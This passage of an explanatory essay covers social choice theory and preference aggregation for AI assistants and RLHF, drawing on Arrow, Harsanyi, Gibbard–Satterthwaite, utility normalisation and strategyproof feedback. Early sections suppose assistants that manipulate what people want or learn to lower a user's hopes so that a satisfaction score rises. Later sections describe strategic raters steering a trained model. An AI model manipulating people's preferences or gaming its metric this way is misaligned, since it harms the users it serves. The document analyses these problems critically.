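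Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria, and none of the others solves the problem. An assistant that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone if it counted his preferences on each day, since converting him means a loss of 100 at first. It would still show people clickbait, which pleases them now and disappoints them later. An assistant could use the preferences people would have developed without it, but then it could not help them develop better ones. Someone could also declare one set of preferences correct, perhaps an idealised set like Yudkowsky's, but then whoever chooses the set faces the difficulty instead.

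The most cautious criterion permits a plan only if every version of the person that could result from the assistant's actions would consider it at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this criterion. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight criteria either encourages unwanted influence or makes the assistant too cautious to be useful.

A better formula over the same numbers can't solve this. Suppose a boy rates his first piano lesson at −100, grows to love music and rates every later lesson at +100. His numbers are the same as Bob's, yet most people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the influence in their own example seem desirable. To tell education from manipulation, a helper has to know how the change came about, for instance whether the person had accurate information and could refuse.

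*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes, such as those that follow careful thought, from changes an AI system may ignore. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences cannot by itself distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. Both positions require a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and that judgement does not come from people's utility functions.

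### Adaptive preferences

People's wants can also shrink without anyone trying to change them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this largely unconscious process from deliberately trying to change one's own wants. The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to people who have grown used to poverty, whose hardship looks small when measured by how many of their desires are satisfied.

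An assistant that controls what people can get may score better when they stop wanting what they don't expect to get. Suppose Ana wants ten things and the assistant has provided four, which gives it a score of 40%. If she loses hope of getting five of the others and stops wanting them, the score rises to 80%, though nothing in her life has improved. An assistant that maximised this score might learn that disappointing her early takes less effort than helping her.

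Carroll and colleagues' criteria give mixed results here. Using Ana's initial preferences works only if the assistant meets her before her wants shrink. Using the preferences she would have had without the assistant fails if poverty would have reduced her wants anyway. The cautious criterion does better than it did for Bob. Ana might still be glad of a clinic, or at least not mind one, even if she has stopped hoping for it, and then every version of her could accept it. But when deprivation has led someone to reject a benefit, such as a woman who has come to believe that girls should not go to school, her present and possible selves disagree again.

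### When people adjust their answers

People can also mislead a helper that has no effect on what they want. Suppose three people share an office and want temperatures of 18, 20 and 25 degrees. Each person enters a number into a thermostat, which sets the temperature to the average. The result is 21 if everyone is honest, but the person who wants 25 can get it by entering 37, since (18 + 20 + 37)/3 = 25.

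The others can do the same. If the thermostat accepts only numbers from 10 to 30, the person who wants 18 ends up reporting 10 and the person who wants 25 ends up reporting 30. The third person reports 20, the temperature settles at 20, and nobody can do better by changing their answer. The extreme reports show only whether each of those two people wants it colder or warmer than 20.

If the thermostat sets the median instead, honest answers give 20 degrees. The person who wants 25 gains nothing by reporting 37, because the middle number is still 20. If she reports less than 20, the temperature falls, which is worse for her. The person who wants 18 can't gain either, since he can only leave the result unchanged or raise it. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

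The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows how rare strategyproof rules are. It covers rules that choose one outcome from people's reported rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person always gets her favourite of the possible outcomes.

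The theorem does not apply to the median if each person has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it in either direction, because this assumption rules out some rankings. It would fail if someone liked 18 and 25 but hated 20. Many choices, such as between a clinic, a park and a library, have no natural order that would make the assumption plausible.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose the person who wants 25 degrees loses three units of comfort for each degree away from their ideal, and the others lose one. The total loss is 17 at 20 degrees and 12 at 25, so an assistant minimising this loss would choose 25. But if it asked people how much each degree mattered to them, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

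### Strategic raters in RLHF

RLHF gives raters similar reasons to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that, when raters differ in ways the system can't see, RLHF implicitly combines their preferences much as the Borda count does, a voting rule that gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose two raters rank three answers A, B, C and three others rank them B, A, C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer A pretend to like B least, B falls to 6 points and A wins with 7.

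In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who want to steer the final model towards their own preferences. They prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

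Preventing all manipulation can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. They use a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in which a strategyproof rule must either follow one rater, the dictator, or choose between two fixed options. For example, suppose the dictator among ten raters values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total welfare of 1, although B would give 9.99.

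This is a worst case, and the result can be much better when preferences have a suitable structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately, as weights on features of the answers, and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for errors in these estimates, it then chooses the model whose welfare is highest under the most pessimistic plausible weights. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but a rater can gain less by lying as the amount of data grows.

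The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently, much as the thermostat could choose any temperature. This condition may not hold if making answers shorter also makes them less complete. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Adding raters reduces one part of the possible loss but increases another. With four times as many raters, each would have to make about sixteen times as many comparisons to stop the second part from growing.

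Developers could instead pay raters in ways that make honesty worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that base payments on how a rater's answers relate to other people's, which can encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

The theorems show what a strategic rater could achieve, but not how many raters behave strategically. A paid annotator who will never use the model has little reason to manipulate it, and one person among thousands may have little effect. The risk is greater when the raters are also the users, or when an organised group wants the model to favour its views. It would be greater still for an assistant that divided a public fund according to reported utilities, because everyone who answered would have something to gain.

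## Can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

Many rules can put different people's utilities on one scale. People's preferences alone don't show which rule is right, but the choice can determine who gets what they want. To isolate the problem, suppose the assistant knows everything about each person's utility function except its unit.

Suppose the fund must pay for either the clinic or the park. Ana's utility is 1 for the clinic and 0 for the park, while Ben's is 0 for the clinic and 0.6 for the park. The clinic has the higher total, so an assistant that adds utilities chooses the clinic. But the unit of Ben's utility is arbitrary. If the assistant doubles his numbers, they still represent the same preferences, but now the park has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.

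The choice of zero point, by contrast, doesn't affect which option has the higher total. Adding 5 to both of Ben's numbers adds 5 to both totals, so the gap between them stays the same. An assistant that adds utilities therefore only has to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts this with the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. If utility is the measure, applying that theory requires knowing who has less of it, not who would gain more.

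### Fact or value judgement

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins became an influential critic of comparing different people's utilities. He thought such comparisons had no scientific content. Hammond (2012), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, quotes his remark that his own comparisons were "more like judgments of value" than judgements anyone could verify. Robbins still thought economists needed value judgements, and in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of a comment from 1938, he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender. They are larger for the assistant, because its designers must give it some way to compare people's utilities before it can add them up.

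Harsanyi thought that philosophers and economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can often tell which friend would enjoy it most by imagining being each friend, with that friend's tastes as well as circumstances. Harsanyi writes a person's utility as V(A, R), where A stands for their circumstances and R for the inherited traits, education and experience that shape their tastes. Because R contains everything that makes people's utilities differ, V is the same function for everyone. Nobody knows V exactly, so people will make mistakes, especially about those from very different cultures, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful.

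This answers Robbins only if V describes something more than preferences, because a theory that predicted every choice Ana and Ben could make would predict the same choices if Ben's numbers were doubled. V might also describe how much satisfaction each of them gets, but Harsanyi admits that this is sometimes impossible to judge. For example, he might never find out whether the admirers of some very obscure abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves. Two people who imagine being Ana and then Ben may also disagree about whose loss is worse. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Harsanyi's theory assumes they would agree, and that many critics dispute this assumption.

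Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons using a more concrete unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This unit could put happiness on a common scale if one such increase matters equally whoever has it. It would not work for preferences about things a person never experiences, such as Carlsmith's wish for a distant utopia.

### Equal range

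Other methods use only the utility numbers, without judging what people feel. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) rescales each person's utility to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then adds up the rescaled utilities. The paper derives this rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, mainly by allowing strength of preference to affect the result.

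*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* explains the rule as a trade-off between people's chances. If the assistant moves one percentage point of probability from Ana's best option to her worst, moving one percentage point from Ben's worst option to his best exactly makes up for it.

If the clinic and the park are the only options, Ana and Ben each have their preferred option at 1 and the other at 0, so both options total 1. The same happens in any disagreement between two people over two options, however much more one of them has at stake. To account for the stakes, the assistant has to rescale over a wider set of options than the ones it is choosing between.

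With "neither" back on the list, the utilities measured at the start apply again. Ana gives the clinic 1, the park 0.4 and "neither" 0, and Ben gives the park 1, the clinic 0.3 and "neither" 0. The park wins by 1.4 to 1.3. Now add a rubbish tip, which Ana considers no worse than "neither". For Ben, the tip is as far below "neither" as the park is above it. The tip therefore becomes the 0 on his scale, which moves the clinic up to 0.65 and leaves the park at 1. The clinic now wins by 1.65 to 1.4, although nobody would choose the tip. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) describes this sensitivity to options that everyone rejects, and credits Arrow with noticing it in 1951.

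*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that when everyone's utilities have the same range, nobody can outweigh the others by reporting enormous utilities. But people can still exaggerate within that range. Before the tip was added to the list, Ana could have won by reporting 0 for the park instead of 0.4, which would have cut the park's total to 1.

The equal-range rule favours people who see options as simply acceptable or unacceptable. Nearly every choice between an acceptable option and an unacceptable one is worth a full point to them, while someone who can imagine a few wonderful and a few terrible outcomes has little at stake in ordinary decisions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give an extreme example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which deals mainly with one person weighing rival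 moral theories. In it, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal range makes a lie as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first, so she shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would instead scale each person's utilities to have the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean, so it depends on every option, not just the two extremes.

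They argue that giving everyone's utilities the same variance gives everyone an equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on a sum of utilities. If each option's utility is a coordinate, a utility function is a point in space, and the functions that express indifference form a line. The ordinary straight-line distance from a point to that line is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Giving everyone an equal say could then mean putting everyone at the same distance from the line. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to giving everyone's utilities the same range.

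Their other argument comes from voting. If the assistant gave one person slightly more weight, its decisions should improve on that person's own rescaled utilities, and by the same amount whoever the person is. They prove that only rescaling everyone's utilities to equal variance achieves this, given complete uncertainty about how much weight the others have.

The economist Amartya Sen had doubted that equal range was especially fair, because other rules look just as symmetrical, such as scaling each person's utilities so that the worst option is 0 and the total is 1. But suppose there are ten options, and one person likes only one of them while another dislikes only one. Under Sen's alternative, the gap between best and worst is 1 for the first person and 1/9 for the second. Equal variance and equal range would each give both people the same gap.

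Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call their conclusion tentative and leave open what rescaling is for. It might reveal how people's utilities really compare, and only this would answer Robbins's objection. It might also be a fair way to limit the influence of someone with very strong preferences, or a way to reach an agreement when there is no fact about how utilities compare.

### One person against the rest

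Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, objects that equal variance could give one very unusual person complete control of a powerful AI. Suppose a fanatic gives exactly one of n options a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The standard deviation of these utilities is √(n − 1)/n. Dividing by it gives the fanatic a variance of 1, like everyone else, and widens the gap between best and worst from 1 to

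n/√(n − 1).

Someone who gives half the options 1 and the other half 0 has a standard deviation of 1/2, so dividing by it widens the gap between the halves to 2. With 10,000 options, the fanatic's gap is about 100. If 49 of these evenly split people all put the fanatic's option in their worse half, choosing it makes them lose at most 98 in total, which is less than the fanatic gains, so the fanatic's option is chosen.

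The fanatic can outvote N such people if there are about 4N² options. For eight billion people, that is roughly 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. A capable planner could easily exceed that number, since a plan with 68 independent yes-or-no decisions has more versions. Cederborg argues that ordinary people would have many nearly best and nearly worst options, because small changes to a good world leave it good. The fanatic accepts only one exact version, which could be the worst possible outcome for everyone else.

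Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also consider measuring spread by the average distance from the median option. That measure makes the problem worse, because the fanatic's gap would be 10,000, while an evenly split person's would still be 2. Equalizing everyone's range would give the fanatic the same gap as everyone else.

Few people, if any, have preferences like the fanatic's, but anyone could claim to. Cederborg accepts that the problem hardly arises when one person weighs moral theories, because that person considers far fewer actions and is unlikely to believe in a theory that calls for harming the others.

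### Which options count?

When utilities are scaled to equal variance, the result depends on how many options of each kind are on the list. Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that adding a copy of an option changes the variance but never the range. If the options are the clinic, the park and neither, equal variance favours the park, because Ben gains 1.67 and Ana loses 1.46 when it is chosen over the clinic. Suppose the assistant instead lists the park twice, once with green benches and once with brown. Neither Ana nor Ben cares about benches, but Ben's gain becomes 1.60 and Ana's loss 1.68, so equal variance now favours the clinic.

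There may be no natural way to count options. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* argues that any way of dividing the possibilities into separate options is arbitrary, and that there are infinitely many options if gambles are included.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's answer is to weight the options by how likely the decision-maker was to face them, judged before any evidence came in. The two versions of the park could then share the weight of one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* agrees that with such weights, accepting a method that is sensitive to copies is more reasonable. But the weights don't prevent the fanatic from having too much influence, and that influence grows the less likely the fanatic's option seemed. If the option has a weight of p, the rescaled gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is again about 100 when p is 1 in 10,000.

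People also disagree about what is likely, and a common scale needs one set of weights for everybody. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that anyone who combines people's preferences over uncertain outcomes has to assume shared probabilities anyway. They are right, but this doesn't show which probabilities to use, and here the probabilities affect how much each person counts as well as what to expect. A designer can defend grouping the two parks together because nobody cares about the difference, but any particular weight for an outcome that only one person wants is much harder to defend.

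The assistant could avoid long lists by rescaling people's utilities for each decision, using only the options available at the time. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every method of this kind can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Such a method would also treat the colour of the benches as being as important as whether to build a clinic.

### Money

Money is a unit that doesn't depend on a list of options. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested giving an extra dollar the same value on every person's scale. Suppose Ana would pay £50 to have the clinic instead of the park, and Ben would pay £200 to have the park instead. On this scale, the park has the higher total value. But if Ben is much richer than Ana, losing £200 may be a smaller sacrifice for him than losing £50 would be for her.

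Scaling utilities so that an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone favours people who care little about extra money, whether because they are rich or for other reasons. Someone who would give away almost everything for a minor cause would have enormous influence. To avoid this risk, another reader proposed using a broad basket of resources instead of money, but that helps only if people care about something in the basket.

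Economists often judge a policy by whether the winners gain enough money to compensate the losers. If the winners actually pay, nobody ends up worse off, so there is no need to compare people's utilities. Usually they don't pay, and Friedman observes in *Utility* that the test then requires the same comparison between people as adding up their gains and losses in money, but makes it harder to notice.

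### A shared virtual commodity

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) generalise the idea of using a good as the unit. Suppose an extra hour of free childcare always raises the utility of whoever receives it, Ana or Ben, by 1, whatever else they have. For either of them, a gain of 3 then equals the gain from three more hours. Doubling Ben's numbers would break the match, because an hour would then raise his utility by 2.

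The unit need not be a physical good. A virtual commodity is any operation φ on the state of the world that works like adding some quantity t of a good. Adding zero changes nothing, and adding t₁ and then t₂ has the same effect as adding t₁ + t₂ at once. For example, φ might increase the quantity of every good by the same percentage. People's utilities are comparable if at least one virtual commodity satisfies

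uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every state x and every quantity t that is possible there. Since φ acts on the world and its definition mentions nobody's preferences, Caradonna and Raines regard it as an objective measuring stick.

Caradonna and Raines prove that every well-behaved utility function has a unit of this kind, and that choosing the unit fixes everything about the function except its zero point. They also consider a planner who has comparable utilities for everyone and compares gains and losses but not levels. The planner treats all people alike, prefers any option that helps someone and harms nobody, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two. They prove that such a planner must rank options by the sum of utilities. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that gains were comparable, whereas this one is based on a definition of when they are.

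Some sets of utilities fail the test. A shared unit has to be a change that benefits everyone, and sometimes no such change exists. If the clinic and the park are the only possibilities, any shift towards one harms either Ana or Ben, so they have no common gain to use as a unit. If they might also get neither, a lower chance of that outcome would benefit both and could serve as the unit.

Money can also fail to provide a common scale. A common way to measure a household's welfare in money is by how much it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines calculate this measure for three households with different tastes. For one combination of goods, they find that six times the first household's response to any small change, minus nine times the second's, plus four times the third's, is always zero. A change that raised all three measures by 1 would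 give 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 instead, so no such change is possible and the households have no shared unit.

The failure can affect policy. In the same example, the third household has twice the income of each of the others and spends most of it on one good. A tax on that good would raise the same revenue as a tax on the good it buys less of. Adding up the money measures favours the tax on the good it buys less of, which spares the richer household. If the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the sum favours taxing the good the richer household mostly buys.

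### Why several units may qualify

People's utilities can be added consistently if they share a unit, but there is often more than one possible unit. In the example with the clinic, the park and neither, the unit could be an extra chance of the clinic in place of neither. Getting the clinic instead of neither raises Ana's utility by 1 and Ben's by 0.3, so the assistant has to divide Ben's numbers by 0.3 to make the gains equal. If the unit is an extra chance of the park, the assistant has to divide Ana's numbers by 0.4 instead.

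| What replaces neither in the unit | Ana: clinic, park | Ben: clinic, park | Total for clinic | Total for park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | 1, 0.4 | 1, 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| The park | 2.5, 1 | 0.3, 1 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Either, with equal odds | 1.43, 0.57 | 0.46, 1.54 | 1.89 | 2.11 |

The assistant builds the park if it measures in clinics and the clinic if it measures in parks. The person who cares less about the unit gets more weight, just as the rich do when the unit is money. With only Ana and Ben to consider, we could justify multiplying Ben's numbers by any positive amount by choosing the right unit, so the criterion doesn't solve the problem of doubling them.

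It rules out much more in a large and varied population, because a single unit has to suit everyone. For gambles over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, Caradonna and Raines prove that only a small family of methods remains. One member is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities with a weight for each person, as in Harsanyi's theory. Equal range is a special case of this sum, in which the unit moves probability from the worst prize to the best. Another member of the family is the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over the worst prize instead of adding them. Its unit raises the chance of every prize except the worst by the same percentage. The rest are mixtures of these types.

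The remaining methods can still rank plans differently. If one plan gives Ana 1 and Ben 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.5, the first has the higher sum and the second has the higher product. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that any of their scales measures what people feel, and they say that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations. Much of Robbins's point therefore still holds. Ana and Ben could both accept that the assistant needs a common unit, but after seeing the table, Ana would argue for parks and Ben for clinics.

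## Which rules combine many people's preferences, and what does each give up?

Every known rule for combining people's preferences gives up something people could reasonably want. Majority votes can contradict one another, adding up utilities ignores how they are distributed, and rules that favour equality can pick a plan that everyone expects to be worse than another. Training a language model on many people's feedback also combines their preferences by some rule, though developers seldom choose that rule on purpose.

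### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the fund could also pay for a library, and a third person, Chloe, has a say.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Park | Library |
| Ben | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Chloe | Library | Clinic | Park |

Ana and Chloe prefer the clinic to the park, Ana and Ben prefer the park to the library, and Ben and Chloe prefer the library to the clinic. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the three majority votes form a cycle, so whatever the assistant builds, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

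The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into one collective ranking. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

- The collective ranking compares every pair of options and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking. This is the Pareto principle.
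- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Independence is the easiest condition to question. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example with five kindergarten children and two plans. Four prefer the first plan, which gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only the second plan would cure. Almost anyone would choose the second plan, but a rule based only on how the children rank the two plans must treat this case like an ordinary four-to-one vote.

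Amartya Sen concluded more generally that Arrow's rules use too little information. He showed that giving the rule a separate utility function for each person isn't enough, because nothing yet links one person's unit to another's. More rules become possible once utilities can be compared between people. Comparing gains and losses allows a rule to add up utilities, and comparing how well off people are allows it to put the worst-off person first. The equal-range rule instead gives up independence, which is why a rubbish tip that nobody wanted could change its choice.

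### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 Harsanyi published what is still the best-known argument for adding up utilities. He assumed that each person and the helper satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and that the helper is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. He proved that the helper's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

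W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

A simplified version with two people shows where the sum comes from. The helper is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are, so its utility depends only on Ana's utility a and Ben's utility b. We can write it as W(a, b), with W(0, 0) = 0. Suppose one fair coin toss leads to either (a, 0) or (0, b), and a second leads to either (a, b) or (0, 0). Both give Ana an expected utility of a/2 and Ben b/2, so both people are indifferent between the tosses and the helper must be too. The helper's expected utility is ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b) for the first toss and ½W(a, b) for the second. These must be equal, so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The same argument with other probabilities shows that W(a, 0) is proportional to a, and W(0, b) to b.

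The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double Ben's numbers and halve his weight, W stays the same, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a common scale for people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post that applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal, drew an objection about "utility monsters", who get far more utility from resources than anyone else. The post's author replied that the designer could give a monster a small weight, which works, although the theorem doesn't justify that choice.

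The post also argues that equality needs no extra term in the sum, because people's utility functions already include their aversion to risk. A reader replied with a case about fairness, in which one agent gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 if 90% becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. If they fight for control, each has a 30% chance of winning. A guarantee of paperclips would leave the second agent worse off than fighting, and a guarantee of staples would leave the first worse off, but a coin toss would give each a 50% chance. A helper that wants both to gain must therefore prefer the toss to either guarantee. No expected-utility maximiser can have that preference, because the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results and so can't be higher than both.

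Another participant suggested using the toss to decide which goal to give the AI. The reader accepted that this works technically, but pointed out that the two agents would be the ones finding a fair outcome and the AI would not share their preference for it.

### When people disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's argument also assumes that everyone agrees how likely each outcome is. Suppose two duellists each expect to win with a probability of 0.9. Winning is worth 1 to either of them, losing is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. Each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from fighting, so both want to fight, and the Pareto principle ranks the duel above not fighting. But exactly one of them will win, so the total utility of the duel is 1 − 5 = −4, whatever probability a helper gives to each result.

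The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people agree on the plan for reasons that can't all be right. If people hold different beliefs, a helper who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference has to follow one person and ignore the rest. This follows from theorems by Mongin and by Hylland and Zeckhauser, which Nakamura (2025) summarises in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*

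Nakamura asks whether vaguer beliefs would help. In this model, people consider several sets of probabilities and treat some as more plausible than others, and the helper may do the same. The helper still has to ignore someone unless at least one set of probabilities is among the most plausible for everybody. The theorem assumes that each person cares about some difference that leaves all the others indifferent. Under that assumption, if Ana thinks a 30% chance of flooding is the most plausible and Ben thinks 31% is, the helper has to ignore Ana or Ben, even though both take anything from 20% to 40% seriously.

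Some economists respond by weakening the Pareto principle, so that the helper must follow a unanimous preference only if people also agree on the relevant probabilities. The helper can then use its own probabilities and stop the duel. This seems right for the duellists, whose beliefs contradict each other. But it also lets a helper overrule a choice that everyone supports, which is dangerous if the helper's own forecast is bad.

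### The sum, the product and the worst-off person

People who think summing utilities gives too little weight to equality usually turn to the Nash product, which multiplies utilities, or to the worst-off rule, which maximizes the lowest utility. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds of rule for households that generate more solar power than their shared grid can carry.

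Suppose Ana and Ben could each supply 10 units, but the line has a capacity of only 12. Ben lives further away, so each of his units takes up two units of capacity and each of Ana's takes up one. If each person's utility is the amount they supply, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Largest product | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
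| Highest minimum | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives nearly all the capacity to Ana, because it produces more utility for her than for Ben. Maximizing the product moves capacity to Ben as long as his utility rises by a larger percentage than hers falls, and it never leaves anyone with zero utility if another option exists. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off person would take any amount from Ana to help Ben slightly, provided she remained better off than he was.

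The rules also require different information. The product doesn't require a common unit, since doubling all of Ben's numbers doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. Unlike the sum, it requires a zero point for each person. The worst-off rule requires comparing how well off people are. A designer who only minimises inequality, instead of using any of the three rules, can do worse still. Hall and colleagues show that the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, ranks costs of 3 and 3 above costs of 1 and 2, though the second pair is better for both people.

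Harsanyi's theorem implies that the product rule and the worst-off rule must each fail one of his conditions once chance is involved. Suppose the assistant can give Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 1, give Ben 10 and Ana 1, or give each of them 4. A coin toss between the two unequal plans has an expected utility of 5.5 for each person, so both prefer it to a certain 4. If the assistant applies either rule to the final results, it chooses 4 each despite their preference. If it applies the rule to their expected utilities, it chooses the toss, but once the coin has landed it would rather switch to 4 each, so it can't be trusted to carry out its plan.

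For a public fund, the second failure seems easier to tolerate. People often accept a lottery as fair, and a designer can commit the assistant to the result in advance. The first failure means overruling everyone for an equality that none of them would choose, given what they would lose.

### Bargaining and threats

John Nash designed the product rule for bargaining, so each person's zero point is usually what they would get if the group failed to agree. The result depends heavily on this fallback. One version of Yudkowsky's proposal gives each person a delegate to represent their extrapolated wishes. The delegates negotiate on the assumption that, if they fail, a randomly chosen person decides everything. This fallback protects minorities, because a majority that ignores them might lose the draw.

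Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it also rewards anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 99 people want the same good future, worth 1 to each of them, and Bill believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If Bill's favourite future is worth −10 to each of the others, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89 to them, and they would give up at most 0.11 to avoid it. If his favourite future is worth −100 to them, the fallback is worth −0.01, so they would do better to accept a future worth 0 to them, in which Bill controls all the resources but leaves them alone. The more harm he wants to do, the more he can demand. A rule that rewards honest answers wouldn't help, because Bill is already reporting his preferences honestly.

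The obvious fixes cause other problems. If the delegates settle everything by majority vote, a united 51% who would mildly enjoy hurting the other 49% can do so, however strongly the 49% object. Cederborg argues that if the delegates may consider only plans that make nobody worse off, they will have nothing to discuss, because among billions of people any action, including doing nothing, is worse for someone. Excluding Bill's cruelty from the start, as Harsanyi would, seems the best of these fixes, but it requires the designers to decide which wishes count. Cederborg would instead give each person real influence over the AI's goals for that person, an influence that none of these rules guarantees.

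### What RLHF aggregates

Developers who use RLHF usually pool comparisons from many people, as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a sufficiently flexible reward model trained this way on unlimited data ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it would win against randomly chosen alternatives.

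*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their actual average win rates. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so a model trained on these answers would favour red, though three of the five people prefer blue. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition.

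Adding a near-duplicate option can also change the result. If we add navy, which everyone ranks just below blue, blue now wins 11 comparisons and red wins 9. This matters for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

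Small changes in procedure also change the rule. Some developers record which answer the majority chose in each pair, but not the size of the majority. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule, and blue beats red. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model restricted to a limited set of features can violate even the Pareto principle, by scoring one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

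Red may still be the better choice. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and the two people who rank blue last may hate it while the other three hardly mind red. The comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks students which answers they prefer from a college admissions chatbot. Most are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who needed the money.

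### How much utility this can cost

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer x to answer y by 0.1, and the other 40% prefer y by 1. The average advantage of y is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34, so y has much the larger total. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry rule, the share of choices that favour x is

0.6/(1 + exp(−0.1β)) + 0.4/(1 + exp(β)).

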